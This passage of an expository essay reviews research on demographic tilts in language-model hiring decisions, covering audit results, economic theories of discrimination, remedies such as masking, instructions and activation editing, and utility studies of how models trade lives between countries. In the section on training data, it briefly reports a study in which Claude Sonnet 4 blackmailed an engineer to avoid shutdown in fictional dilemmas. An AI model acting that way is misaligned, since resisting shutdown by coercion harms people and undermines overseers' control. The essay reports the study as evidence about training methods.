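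It is harder to explain why asking for reasons removes the gap in one setting but not in another. A person might notice a prejudice by thinking a decision over, but the models' reasoning shows no sign of this. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision flipped with the candidate's race or gender, and found that its written reasoning never mentioned either.

Models often fail to mention the influence of gender or race, but not always. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on the same set of résumés. They counted an influence as unstated if the model cited it in no more than 30 per cent of the decisions that flipped. By this standard, five models had an unstated tilt towards women and five towards Black-associated names, mostly of about 3 to 5 points. In many other cases the models did cite gender or race,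 though these citations include answers that mentioned it only to dismiss it.

No new theory is needed when a model's explanation omits the reason for its choice. Prejudiced employers rarely write down their prejudice, so economists infer it from their choices. But such an explanation can't be used to tell whether the model's choice came from a taste or a belief.

### Open and covert bias

Older research found that models could express favourable views of a group and still associate it with bad things. According to Lukk, Hofmann and co-authors (2024) found that tuning with human feedback seemed to widen this gap between stated views and associations. Bai and co-authors (2025) argued that comparisons reveal a model's hidden associations and predict its decisions better than separate judgements do. Both studies describe models that are now outdated, but they raised the possibility that tuning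 changes a model's behaviour only when a question is plainly about race.

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism in the base and tuned versions of Llama 3, a 2024 model family. They asked the 70-billion-parameter versions whether they agreed with linking "black" to guilt, weapons or negative words. The base model agreed 49.6 per cent of the time and the tuned one 8.1 per cent. But when the models had to match "black" and "white" with the words themselves, tuning raised the share of answers that made those links from 64.1 to 91.4 per cent.

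Measurements inside the smaller, 8-billion-parameter version suggest that the tuned model treated "black" as a colour in the matching task. When Sun and colleagues shifted its internal state towards the racial meaning, the share of bad associations fell from 97.3 to 71.2 per cent. They conclude that tuning made the model blind to race, so its safeguards did not activate.

The same result undermines the claim that the matching task measures racial bias. If the model processes "black" as a colour, then linking it with a revolver may have little to do with people. When Sun and colleagues used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the tuned model gave the biased answer 38.5 per cent of the time. Chance would produce 50 per cent, so the model tended to favour Black names, as in the hiring audits.

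It remains possible, as conjectured earlier, that a model applies what it learned about race or gender in tuning only when the input signals either one clearly enough. Rozado's result fits this, since the gender line made gender plainer and increased the tilt. Becker's and Phelps's theories include no such condition, but the unconscious associations of Cunningham and de Quidt's third kind of manager come close.

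### A chooser with nothing at stake

A model neither gains nor loses from its choice of candidate. Many human recruiters are in nearly the same position, because they spend their employer's money and may never learn how the hire worked out.

But experiments with real stakes seem to give the reverse of Rozado's result. In *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*, Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman (2012) had 554 American students act as employers. Each chose between a worker on offer and a random one from the pool, then earned a dollar for every correct answer the chosen worker gave in a second round of adding numbers or finding words. The employers knew the offered worker's gender and first-round score, which was either 10, the pool's average, or 9. Men and women performed about equally well.

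Harvard Kennedy School's *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*, a summary of the version published in 2016, reports that employers who saw one worker at a time preferred men for the maths task and women for the verbal one, and some passed over better performers to do so. When employers saw a man and a woman together, the gender gap disappeared and they chose by score. In Rozado's models, by contrast, comparing candidates side by side made a slight preference larger.

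The lack of a stake is only one possible reason why the models' choices differed from those of the students in Bohnet and colleagues' experiment. The students compared candidates who always differed in past performance, so they could see who was the better worker. Rozado's pairs of candidates were closely matched and had no common score, so gender was one of the few clear differences between them. An audit could give a model the students' exact task, with the same two scores. If the model chose by score, the contrast would come from the candidates' files and not from the lack of a stake.

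Someone with nothing to gain might also discriminate out of concern for a group's members, for instance by keeping women off night shifts. This is called paternalistic discrimination. A model could similarly favour groups that its training presents as needing help. But this explanation predicts that models would protect women from eviction and layoffs at least as strongly as they favour them for promotion, and Rozado found almost no such protection. It also predicts that models would favour disabled candidates, but the tuned models penalise them.

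### Preferences from raters and rules

A model's preferences come partly from raters, who resemble the customers in Becker's theory, and partly from principles its developers wrote down. The written principles are like a diversity policy that a personnel officer follows without sharing its aims. Economists who look only at the officer's decisions will see that gender counts in them and may call this a taste.

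Following a norm can also explain some of the instability, because a person applies a rule only if it covers the case and they notice that it does. Karvonen and Marks's models followed the instruction not to discriminate in a short prompt but partly failed to in a longer one, much as an official might apply a rule in a simple case and overlook it in a long file. This is not dilution in Cunningham and de Quidt's sense, though, because the extra details were about the company and the model judged one candidate at a time.

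Combining the rankings of many raters may produce inconsistent preferences even when each rater is consistent. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so a model trained on their votes has no single consistent ranking to learn. Committees of people have the same problem, but it is still a reason not to treat a tuned model as one person with one set of preferences.

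### Playing the employer

Prompts often assign a model a role. Rozado's prompts for the Manhattan Institute, for example, cast it as an editor at a leading newspaper. The model may then make the choice that such a person would make, or that its training text suggests such a person would make. If so, the demographic preference comes from the assigned role and could change with a different one.

*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) offers some support. When six models acted as recruiters, women's average score was 7.53 out of 10 for job advertisements in cooperative language and 6.72 for those in assertive language. Men's scores did not change. When the models acted as job-seekers and rated their own interest in the job, the effect largely disappeared. A single belief that women fit badly into assertive workplaces should have shown up in both roles, although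 interest in a job is not quite the same as suitability for it.

Role-playing poorly explains the direction of the main tilts. A model that imitated real employers would call back fewer Black applicants. It might instead imitate the idealised employer that companies describe on their careers pages. Karvonen and Marks tested a version of this by deleting all the phrases about diversity from Meta's description, and the advantage for women and Black candidates stayed about the same. Details about General Motors and Palantir produced tilts in the same direction. An idealised employer would also have no reason to penalise disability. Lukk found racial gaps without assigning the model a role, so an assigned role is not necessary to produce them.

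People play roles at work too. An employee may reject an applicant because "we don't hire people like that here", whatever they think in private. But other people can learn the employee's private views from their life outside the job. Changing a model's prompt may only produce another role, and it is unclear whether the model has a view apart from the roles it plays.

### One tilt at many firms

Kline and colleagues found that human employers differ widely in how much they discriminate. In Becker's theory, this matters because workers from a disliked group can seek out the least prejudiced employers. The wage gap then depends on the most prejudiced employer whose jobs they still need, not on the average one. If every firm uses the same model, these workers can't find a less prejudiced employer.

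A shared culture can lead many employers to favour the same groups, but each still judges separately, with different moods and blind spots. Copies of one model repeat the same judgement, and this degree of uniformity has no close human counterpart, even among firms that buy their hiring tests from one supplier. The uniformity affects the consequences of a preference but does not explain its cause.

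Of the causes, the missing stake, the raters and the written norms all have human counterparts that economists can already describe. Role-playing is new only in that a single sentence can change the role. The larger omission is an account of when a preference takes effect. Becker and Phelps take the weight on group membership as given, and Cunningham and de Quidt let it vary only with the attributes of the people compared. A theory of language models would also have to explain how that weight changes when the model is given a paragraph about the company or asked to reason first. Karvonen and Marks could not predict which combinations of details would produce a gap, but they could predict its direction, because every gap that appeared favoured women or Black candidates.

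## What each explanation implies for reducing a tilt

An employer can try to reduce a tilt by masking, which means removing names and other signs of group membership from a file before the model processes it. The employer can also give the model more information about each candidate or tell it not to discriminate. Anyone with access to the model itself can change its training data or edit its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. The table shows what each explanation predicts. The last column is for a tilt that depends on context, meaning that unrelated details in the prompt change how much group membership counts.

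| Remedy | Taste | Accurate belief | Inaccurate belief | Overcorrection | Dependence on context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking every sign of the group | tilt disappears | tilt disappears, predictions get worse | tilt disappears, predictions may improve | tilt disappears | tilt disappears in every context |
| More information about candidates | tilt stays | tilt shrinks | tilt usually shrinks | as for taste or belief | tilt may shrink or grow |
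| Instruction not to discriminate | works if the model complies | works if the model complies, predictions get worse | works if the model complies, but correcting the belief is better | may strengthen the tilt | works in some prompts only |
| Changed training data | examples of equal treatment help | examples of equal treatment help, true facts don't | true facts about the groups help | more even-handed examples help | helps only in situations like the examples |
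| Activation editing | tilt disappears | tilt disappears, predictions get worse | tilt disappears, predictions may improve | tilt disappears | tilt disappears in every context |

Masking and activation editing should remove a tilt whatever its cause, because a model can't act on a taste or belief about a group it can't detect. The effect on the model's predictions of performance depends on the cause. Hiding the group discards useful information if the groups differ and removes an error if they don't. A belief can also exaggerate a real difference. In the earlier example of a stereotype that doubles the real gap, the employer estimates two candidates' abilities at 57 and 53, when the correct estimates are 56 and 54. With the group hidden, both estimates would be about 55, so each would still be off by about one point.

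Overcorrection is a claim about where a tilt came from, so most entries in its column depend on whether tuning instilled a taste or a belief. The exception is the effect of instructions. If a model learned to favour women from examples of objections to discrimination, a reminder not to discriminate could strengthen the tilt because it resembles those examples. An instruction not to favour disadvantaged groups should then work better than the reminder.

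### Masking and the clues that remain

In the Manhattan Institute experiments, deleting the gender field lowered women's share of favourable decisions only from 56.4 to 54.1 per cent, which removed just over a third of the tilt in log odds. The names remained, and most of them still indicated the candidate's gender. Names also remained in the ethnicity experiments, but the very small disadvantage for white candidates disappeared when the ethnicity field was deleted.

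The experiment set in Japan, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, also removed the names, using a program that detects personal details to replace each name with a placeholder. Women's lead of 0.139 points on a ten-point scale fell by 0.135. The design guaranteed this result because only the name differed between the male and female versions. Masking it made the prompts identical, so any remaining gap was noise. GPT-4o also refused to evaluate 42 per cent of the masked files, apparently because the placeholder triggered its safety filter.

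Real résumés contain other clues to ethnicity and gender. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 4,000 versions of 100 neutral résumés for Singapore, covering four ethnicities and two genders. The languages a candidate spoke were enough to infer ethnicity, and hobbies and activities helped to infer gender.

Karvonen and Marks found that a college can have the same effect. They added an alumni group to anonymous résumés, from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one in the same city (Georgetown or Emory). When given details about the employer, the models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. Neutralising the models' internal representation of race reduced the gap, which suggests that race was at least partly responsible, although a college also conveys prestige and other things.

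Testing whether masking has worked is also difficult. *Beyond the Name* (2026) used nine open-weight models to compare 620 résumés in 41,717 pairs. When the models had to choose one résumé from each pair, the selection-rate ratio was 0.39, which would normally suggest severe discrimination. The study attributes this low ratio to the answer format and the order of the candidates.

Masking can also bring back an older bias. If managers underrate women and a model favours women to correct for it, hiding gender removes the correction but leaves the low ratings in the file. Masking a candidate's disability could hide the reason for an employment gap while leaving the gap visible.

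### More information about candidates

When résumés included a work history, the tuned models in the audit by Wang and colleagues penalised disabled candidates less but favoured women more. According to the table, the penalty should shrink in this way if it comes from a belief about ability. An employer who asked for fuller records might reduce the tilt against disabled candidates but increase the tilt towards women.

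### Telling the model not to discriminate

Early results with instructions were encouraging. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from that year, on 70 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to offer someone a job or approve a loan. The study varied the person's age, race and gender and measured how the log odds of a yes differed from those for a white man aged 60. Without any instruction, the model favoured women, non-binary people and people who weren't white, and disfavoured older people.

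The researchers then added various statements to the prompt. One of the most effective said that discrimination was illegal. Another said that the profile included protected characteristics only because of a technical quirk, and asked the model to decide as if it had seen a version without them. Each of these two reduced the average effect across seven demographic attributes to about 0.15. The new decisions still correlated with the original ones at about 0.92.

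An effect of 0.15 would raise an even chance of a yes to about 54 per cent. This is slightly larger than the effect of being a woman in Wang and colleagues' audit, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison. A high correlation doesn't show that the decisions stayed the same, since an instruction could make a model stricter with everyone and leave the correlation high. Rewriting the question in other styles, such as an emotional plea or a formal list, changed the average effect over about as wide a range as the instructions did.

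Tamkin and colleagues also told the model not to use affirmative action. If overcorrection caused the tilt, this instruction should have worked especially well, but it was not among the three statements they singled out as most effective. The plain statement about the law was one of those three. Its effectiveness is weak evidence, from a single old model, against the prediction that reminders about discrimination strengthen a tilt.

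Instructions were no longer enough to prevent demographic gaps once Karvonen and Marks added details about a company to the prompt. They tried four instructions, ranging from a brief legal reminder to a detailed statement of fair-hiring principles. Every prompt contained one of the four, so the experiment doesn't show how large the gaps would have been without any instruction.

The Japanese study's instruction failed even without a long company description. It told five models to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name. Women's average lead fell from 0.162 to 0.137 points, a change within the margin of error. The confidence interval rules out a reduction of more than 0.068 points, about 40 per cent of the lead. In Llama 3.3 70B, the lead grew and became statistically significant, though this could be chance. The study tried only one wording,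 so another might work better.

Other studies of fairness instructions have had mixed results. Keita and colleagues cite Glazko and colleagues (2024), who found that the instructions reduced disability bias, and Hofmann and colleagues (2024), who found that they only hid bias.

All these instructions tell a model how to decide, and none addresses what it may believe. If a false belief causes the tilt, telling the model that men and women have performed equally well in the job might work where a command doesn't.

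### Editing the model's activations

Karvonen and Marks had more success by changing the model's internal state. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Their method finds the part of this list that varies with race or gender and makes it neutral.

They first ran the model on short invented texts about people from two groups, for example people with white-associated and Black-associated names. At each layer, they averaged the activations for each group, which gives two lists, **r**₊ and **r**₋. They subtracted one from the other and divided each number in the result by its standard deviation, **σ**, so that numbers that vary a lot anyway don't dominate. Finally, they rescaled the list to length 1. The result is a direction, **u**, that represents race at that layer:

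$$\mathbf{u} \;\propto\; \frac{\mathbf{r}_{+}-\mathbf{r}_{-}}{\boldsymbol{\sigma}}.$$

The position of an activation **v** along this direction is its projection, ⟨**v**, **u**⟩. The neutral point, *m*, is halfway between the positions of the two group averages. As the model reads a résumé, the edit moves each activation to the neutral point:

$$\mathbf{v}' = \mathbf{v} - \big(\langle \mathbf{v},\mathbf{u}\rangle - m\big)\,\mathbf{u}.$$

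Suppose the group averages lie at 2 and 4, so *m* is 3. An activation at 3.7 then moves back by 0.7, and everything at right angles to **u** stays the same. Karvonen and Marks made this change for race and gender together, at every layer and for every piece of text. (With two edits at once, both positions end up exactly neutral only if the two directions are at right angles.)

The edit uses the midpoint because the simpler edit of setting the position to zero left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. Zero may be far from any value those models normally produce along that direction.

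The edit reduced the gaps in interview rates to below 1 percentage point in most cases and below 2.5 in all cases. In settings where the models had shown no bias, it changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 points in Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 in Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 in Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 in Gemma 3 12B.

The directions came from short texts, but the edit also worked on real résumés and when only a college hinted at race. The models therefore seem to represent race in a similar way whatever the clue. A company description probably changes how much weight they give that representation. This fits the context account, which predicts that an edit will work in prompts where an instruction fails.

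The method requires access to a model's internals, which the customers of most commercial models don't have. Karvonen and Marks tested it only for race (Black and white candidates) and gender (men and women), so it's unknown whether the edit would remove a disability penalty. They also report that a related method, which Nguyen and Tan (2025) tested on two smaller models, reduced racial bias by only about half, and that the edit transferred poorly between prompts.

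An edit can change a model's output without removing the underlying information. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports tests on Llama 2 7B, an old model, in which researchers pushed its internal state from one gender towards the other. They then trained a probe, a small program that predicts the original gender from the altered state. A common method made the model favour words for the new gender in 92.6 per cent of cases, yet the probe identified the original gender 99.3 per cent of the time, compared with 78.1 per cent before any change. The best method lowered the probe's accuracy to 63.3 per cent but made it harder to read the person's profession. Karvonen and Marks's edit instead moves both genders to the same point, but information about gender could remain in parts of the activation that the edit doesn't change.

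Removing a tilt with activation editing doesn't show whether it was a taste or a belief. Let *g* be the model's representation of whether a candidate is a woman. A taste adds some multiple of *g* to the value of choosing the candidate, and a belief adds some multiple of *g* to the candidate's estimated ability. If the edit gives every candidate the same *g*, the advantage disappears in either case. MMLU scores can't distinguish the two either, because MMLU doesn't measure how well the model predicts job performance.

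A more informative edit would hold the model's representation of competence constant and leave gender unchanged. If the tilt then disappeared, it probably worked through a belief about ability, whereas a tilt that remained would more likely reflect a taste. Fuentes and Mueller's work on small models suggests how to find such a representation, but the representations they found didn't always match what drove the models' decisions, so a tilt that survived the edit would not be conclusive evidence of a taste.

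### Changing the training data

Fewer of Olmo 3's safety examples mention disability than race or gender, so an obvious remedy is to add more examples about disability. About 5,100 safety examples mention disability and about 6,400 mention gender, so only about 1,300 more would be needed to match gender. Equalising the number of examples that argue for equal standing would take more careful selection.

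Wang and colleagues did not test this remedy. A fair test would be to tune one copy of the base model with the extra disability examples and another with the same number of examples on an unrelated subject. If the penalty fell only in the first copy, that would show the disability examples had reduced it. It wouldn't prove that a shortage of such examples had caused the penalty, because adding them could reduce a penalty that had another cause. Removing examples about gender until they were as rare as those about disability would test the cause more directly. If representation in the data matters as much as Wang and colleagues suggest, the advantage for women should shrink.

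The explanation also affects what the new examples should contain. If the model penalises disabled candidates because it overestimates the cost of adjustments at work, accurate information about that cost should help. If it has a taste against them, examples of equal treatment are more likely to work.

Training the model on résumé pairs like those in the audit might improve little except the audit result. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found a similar problem when they tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional ethical dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour that closely resembled the test reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

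However, training on situations so close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate, broader audits. A model trained on a much smaller set of examples, in which it advised *users* about their own ethical dilemmas, did as well on the original test and better on a broader assessment. By analogy, a model that had practised on résumé pairs might pass a hiring audit but still treat disabled people worse when it assessed tenants or borrowers, which would make the audit less useful for detecting the problem. Training that explained why a disability often has no bearing on someone's work might carry over better to other decisions, but nobody has shown this for demographic tilts.

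The effect of new examples may also depend on what the model learned before tuning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents about how they should behave, then on the usual tuning examples. Models tuned on identical examples could end up with different values if the earlier documents differed. Adding disability examples might therefore help Olmo 3 and do little for another model, or the reverse.

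### Requiring equal selection rates

An employer could leave the language model as it is and require it to select both groups at the same rate, if necessary by lowering the threshold for one of them. *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) studies a rule like this for human employers. It uses the model described earlier, in which low expectations of a group discourage its members from training. Training is worthwhile only if it raises a worker's chance of a better job enough to cover the cost. The table uses invented figures to show how this gain depends on the employer's standard.

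| Standard for the better job | Chance if trained | Chance if untrained | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 20% | 2% | 18 points |
| Moderate | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| Very low | 98% | 85% | 13 points |

Suppose employers believe that few workers in group B have trained, so they hold B workers to a very high standard. If the rule leads employers to adopt a moderate standard, B workers gain more from training, more of them train, and the negative belief can disappear. If employers lower the standard much further, B workers get the job almost regardless of training, so fewer of them train. The employers' low opinion then persists, and it is accurate partly because the rule reduced the incentive to train. Coate and Loury prove that either outcome is possible even when the groups start out equal.

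People may respond better than this in practice. In *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018) paid firms in a laboratory market to hire workers who faced discrimination. The subsidies nearly eliminated the discrimination, and their size and duration made little difference.

For a language model, the warning about incentives applies only if applicants know about the lower threshold and change their behaviour. The existing advantage for women, worth less than three months of experience, is too small to affect many decisions about training. A strict rule of equal rates could have a larger effect if the groups' records differed a lot. The cause of the tilt also determines how long the rule must last. Coate and Loury point out that a rule against taste-based discrimination must stay in place until employers' tastes change. A model's taste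 might not change until its developer retrains it.

### People who review the model's choices

Employers often rely on a person to catch a model's mistakes, but people tend to follow biased recommendations. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people in the United States screened résumés in 1,526 scenarios. Each scenario included two qualified white men, two qualified men from one other racial group, and one unqualified man. Participants had four minutes to choose three of the five, so those who chose only qualified candidates had to favour one group. The researchers simulated the AI recommendations to control their bias. The table shows the results for high-status jobs.

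| AI recommendation | Recommendations favouring white candidates | Participants favouring white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Only white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| No white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants followed moderately biased advice almost exactly and resisted extreme bias only slightly. Even those who thought the advice was poor were influenced by it. When it recommended no white candidates for high-status jobs, they became about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates than without advice. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand seemed to make some participants' choices less stereotyped, by up to 13 points, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

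The qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants could follow the advice without choosing a worse one. They might have resisted more if the advice had favoured clearly weaker candidates, or if they had been professional recruiters with more time. But a demographic tilt matters most when candidates are closely matched, which is when a reviewer has least reason to object.

The tilts in real audits are also much smaller than the simulated biases, so they are harder to notice. If a model chooses women over equally good men 53 per cent of the time, a reviewer would need to see about 2,200 such choices to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the tilt. Asking the model to explain its choices may not help, and Tan and colleagues found that it can increase bias. An employer can detect a small tilt more easily by swapping the gender labels on thousands of files and running the model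 again.

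## What a tilt shows about a model's values

A model that picks women over equally qualified men 53 times in 100 does not necessarily value women more than men. Inferring that it does confuses two meanings of "value". The model's choices may reveal a stable weight on gender, and we can call that weight a value, but it only predicts whom the model will pick. Valuing women more than men implies a greater regard for their interests in general. A manager who breaks ties in favour of women because the team has few of them gives weight to gender without caring less about men.

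The weight would also have to be stable. The most extensive tests of stability come from research outside hiring, on how many lives from one country a model would trade for a life from another.

### Trading lives between countries

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to compare outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 per cent. The researchers described two outcomes in each prompt, asked which implied state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They swapped the order of the options and usually asked each question ten times.

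They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the choices. Each outcome has an average utility *m* and a variance *v*. The probability of choosing the first of two outcomes over the second is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1-m_2}{\sqrt{v_1+v_2}}\right).$$

Here Φ is the same normal curve as in the hiring thresholds. If the two averages are equal, the model is equally likely to choose either option. The fitted utilities predicted choices better in larger models, and the largest models had circular preferences (*x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*) less than 1 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in these models.

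To compare lives, they fitted a curve for the utility of saving *N* people from country *X*:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X.$$

If *a* is the same for two countries, *M* American lives are worth as much to the model as *N* Japanese lives when

$$\frac{M}{N} = e^{(b_{\text{Japan}}-b_{\text{US}})/a}.$$

For GPT-4o, this rate was roughly 10 American lives to 1 Japanese life, and about 10 Christian lives to 1 atheist life. Arctotherium reports in *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* that in the same research, a Nigerian life was worth about 20 American lives. Pakistanis, Indians, Brazilians and Chinese ranked next, in that order, and Americans ranked last. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

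A rate of ten to one can come from a strong preference for one nationality or from a weak response to the number of people. Suppose the difference between two utilities has a standard deviation of 1. If *a* is 1, a rate of 10 requires a utility gap of 2.3, and the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life 99 per cent of the time. If *a* is only 0.1, because the model hardly responds to the number of people, a gap of 0.23 is enough, and it would choose the Japanese life 59 per cent of the time. The rate is one weight divided by another, like the value of a tilt in years of education, so it can be large because the weight on the number of people is small.

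### Changing the question

The order of the options can change a model's answer, most often when it has no clear preference. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. It consistently chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues infer that always answering "A" indicates indifference. Averaging over the two orders counts such answers as an even split. Utilities fitted to these averages also predicted the models' other choices better.

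A tilt can disappear when the model is allowed to say that it is indifferent. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, had GPT-4o compare lives from the same 11 countries on two scales. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, it ranked the countries unequally, as before. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose the midpoint for every pair of countries. Many other models also avoid taking sides when they can. When *Mind the Gap* (2026) offered 24 models the answers "equal preference" and "depends", those answers made up between 48.2 and 100 per cent of stated preferences.

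A model that gives a neutral answer may still have a preference. Tuning may have trained it to decline such comparisons, and a preference too slight to show in neutral answers can still settle every tie when the model has to choose. For hiring, the forced choice may even be the more realistic test, because an employer with one vacancy can't appoint both candidates. But a tilt in forced choices is much weaker evidence that a model values some people's lives less.

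The wording of the question is ambiguous, too. A model asked which state of the world it prefers might choose the more welcome news rather than decide whom to save. News that a sick person has recovered also implies that the person was ill, and how surprising that is may vary by country. A model could therefore rank the news items differently while valuing all the lives equally.

Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities stayed much the same when they translated the questions into seven languages, introduced typing errors, relabelled the options or put long programming logs before the questions. But the model still had the same bare question to answer. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task as well. Their five models made more than 1.2 million choices, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or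 a video script. The broad order of outcomes held, but the rates of exchange shifted by a median factor of 2.47, enough to turn a rate of 10 into about 4 or 25.

In a related test, the models compared 15 countries on traits such as which has the more interesting culture. Compared with its average across contexts, every model ranked richer "Global North" countries higher when given only the bare question, and "Global South" countries higher when writing a video script. An audit that uses only a bare prompt may therefore measure one end of a model's range instead of its middle.

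Judgements about job applicants also depend on format. Khan and colleagues had five models compare cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Some preferences changed when the models had to give reasons first, when the rating scale had more points, or when the model played a career coach instead of a hiring manager.

### From choices to other behaviour

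People usually make an effort for things they value. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the same is true of models. They first fitted utilities for seven newer models, and these utilities predicted 94 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting. They then told each model that if its essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition, the sponsor would fund a particular outcome. The outcome was either one the model had ranked high, such as saving people of a nationality it favoured, or one it had ranked low. Other models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake.

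The models' own rankings of outcomes had no detectable effect on the quality of their work. Work done for the high-ranked outcome won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons, which is no better than chance. The models could do better, since work written after a plea for effort won 76.8 per cent of the time. They also did worse when the prize would fund something plainly harmful, so the stakes in a prompt can matter.

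Zhou and Ackerman cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences did predict some other behaviour, namely which donations the models recommended and what they refused to do. Recommending a charity is much more like the original choice than writing a good essay is. An auditor is concerned with hiring decisions themselves, so a tilt in them matters whether or not it extends to other behaviour. But the auditor can't infer from that tilt that the model would, for example, put less effort into a man's cover letter.

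*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of research that applies psychological tests to models, describes their value profiles as "highly context-dependent and methodologically fragile". *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) argues that models express values flexibly but within limits. Hiring tilts fit the second view better, because company details changed the size of the gaps in Karvonen and Marks's experiment but not their direction.

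### How the cause changes the verdict

Even a stable tilt supports different conclusions depending on its cause. The table uses a tilt towards women as the example.

| Cause of the tilt | What the auditor may conclude | Where else to expect it |
|---|---|---|
| Taste | The model gives weight to gender itself | Decisions in which working ability is irrelevant, such as choosing a tenant |
| False belief | The model is wrong about how well men and women work | Decisions that depend on the same ability, unless the prompt states it |
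| Trained rule | The model applies a norm that it learned from developers or raters | Cases that resemble the training examples |
| Context | The model favours women in prompts of this kind | Unknown until someone tests other prompts |

A taste for one group comes closest to a value in the ordinary sense. Women had an advantage in most of the favourable decisions the Manhattan Institute studied, including those about tenants and asylum seekers, which is some evidence of such a taste. But they had almost no advantage in decisions about layoffs and evictions, which is evidence against a general regard for women's interests.

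A model that acts on a false belief may still be trying to pick the best worker, as the employer wants, but with wrong information. The belief is still harmful, since the candidate loses the job whatever the cause, and we often blame people for thinking badly of a group without evidence. But the auditor should report the belief as a factual error, which accurate information might correct.

If raters rewarded answers that favoured women, the model may be applying a rule that reflects their values rather than its own, much as a clerk applies a policy. The distinction matters less if the model applies the rule in new situations and keeps applying it when instructed not to, because the rule then functions much like a value. In the Japanese experiment, an instruction to ignore gender barely reduced women's lead, which is a small piece of evidence for such persistence.

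### Misaligned with whom?

Whether a tilt is a fault depends on the standard used to judge it, and people disagree about which standard to use. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* holds that a screener that favours either group fails the basic requirement of equal treatment.

One argument for that view is that the two people in the pair have submitted the same evidence, and the one who loses has usually done nothing to hold the other back. Group membership is also only a rough measure of disadvantage, so a preference based on it can favour a surgeon's daughter over a cleaner's son. People who disagree about history can still accept a rule that ignores group membership, because it would protect them whichever group they belonged to. The rule matters more when many employers use the same model, since a rejected candidate can't look for a firm with the opposite tilt.

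Supporters of group correction reply that two candidates with identical files may not have been treated identically before they applied. If earlier judges were harsher on one candidate, a model that doesn't adjust for this repeats their mistake. A neutral model also leaves Black applicants at a disadvantage in a labour market where other employers give them 32 per cent fewer positive responses. An advantage that mostly decides between closely matched candidates does an employer little harm and could help the group a great deal.

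The argument about harsh judges is partly factual. If it is right, treating equal ability equally requires a correction, and performance data could show how large that correction should be. The argument about other employers is about justice, so performance data could not settle whether one firm should make up for another's discrimination.

The tilts in the audit by Wang and colleagues satisfy neither standard well. They breach equal treatment by definition. Only the advantage for Black candidates would help correct discrimination in hiring, and on the log scale it is about a fifth as large as the penalty they face from human employers. Employers already favour women slightly on average, and the models favour them more, even in occupations where most workers are women. Disabled applicants face the largest penalty from human employers, and the models penalise them too. The advantage for women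 would also be a poorly targeted remedy for lower pay or slower promotion.

Developers' published aims mostly favour equal treatment. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, models should apply consistent standards and treat similar cases alike unless there is a relevant difference. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude lists both equal and fair treatment of all individuals and the protection of vulnerable groups among the considerations Claude should weigh, but does not specify how to balance the two in hiring. Neither document includes an advantage for women or a penalty for disability among its aims, so the tilts are probably unintended.

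System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, may not reveal such a tilt. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4, both from 2025, give results on BBQ, a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes. When a BBQ question doesn't contain enough information, the correct answer is that it can't be determined. A model can learn to give that answer and still favour one group when it has to pick a candidate.

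### What the law requires

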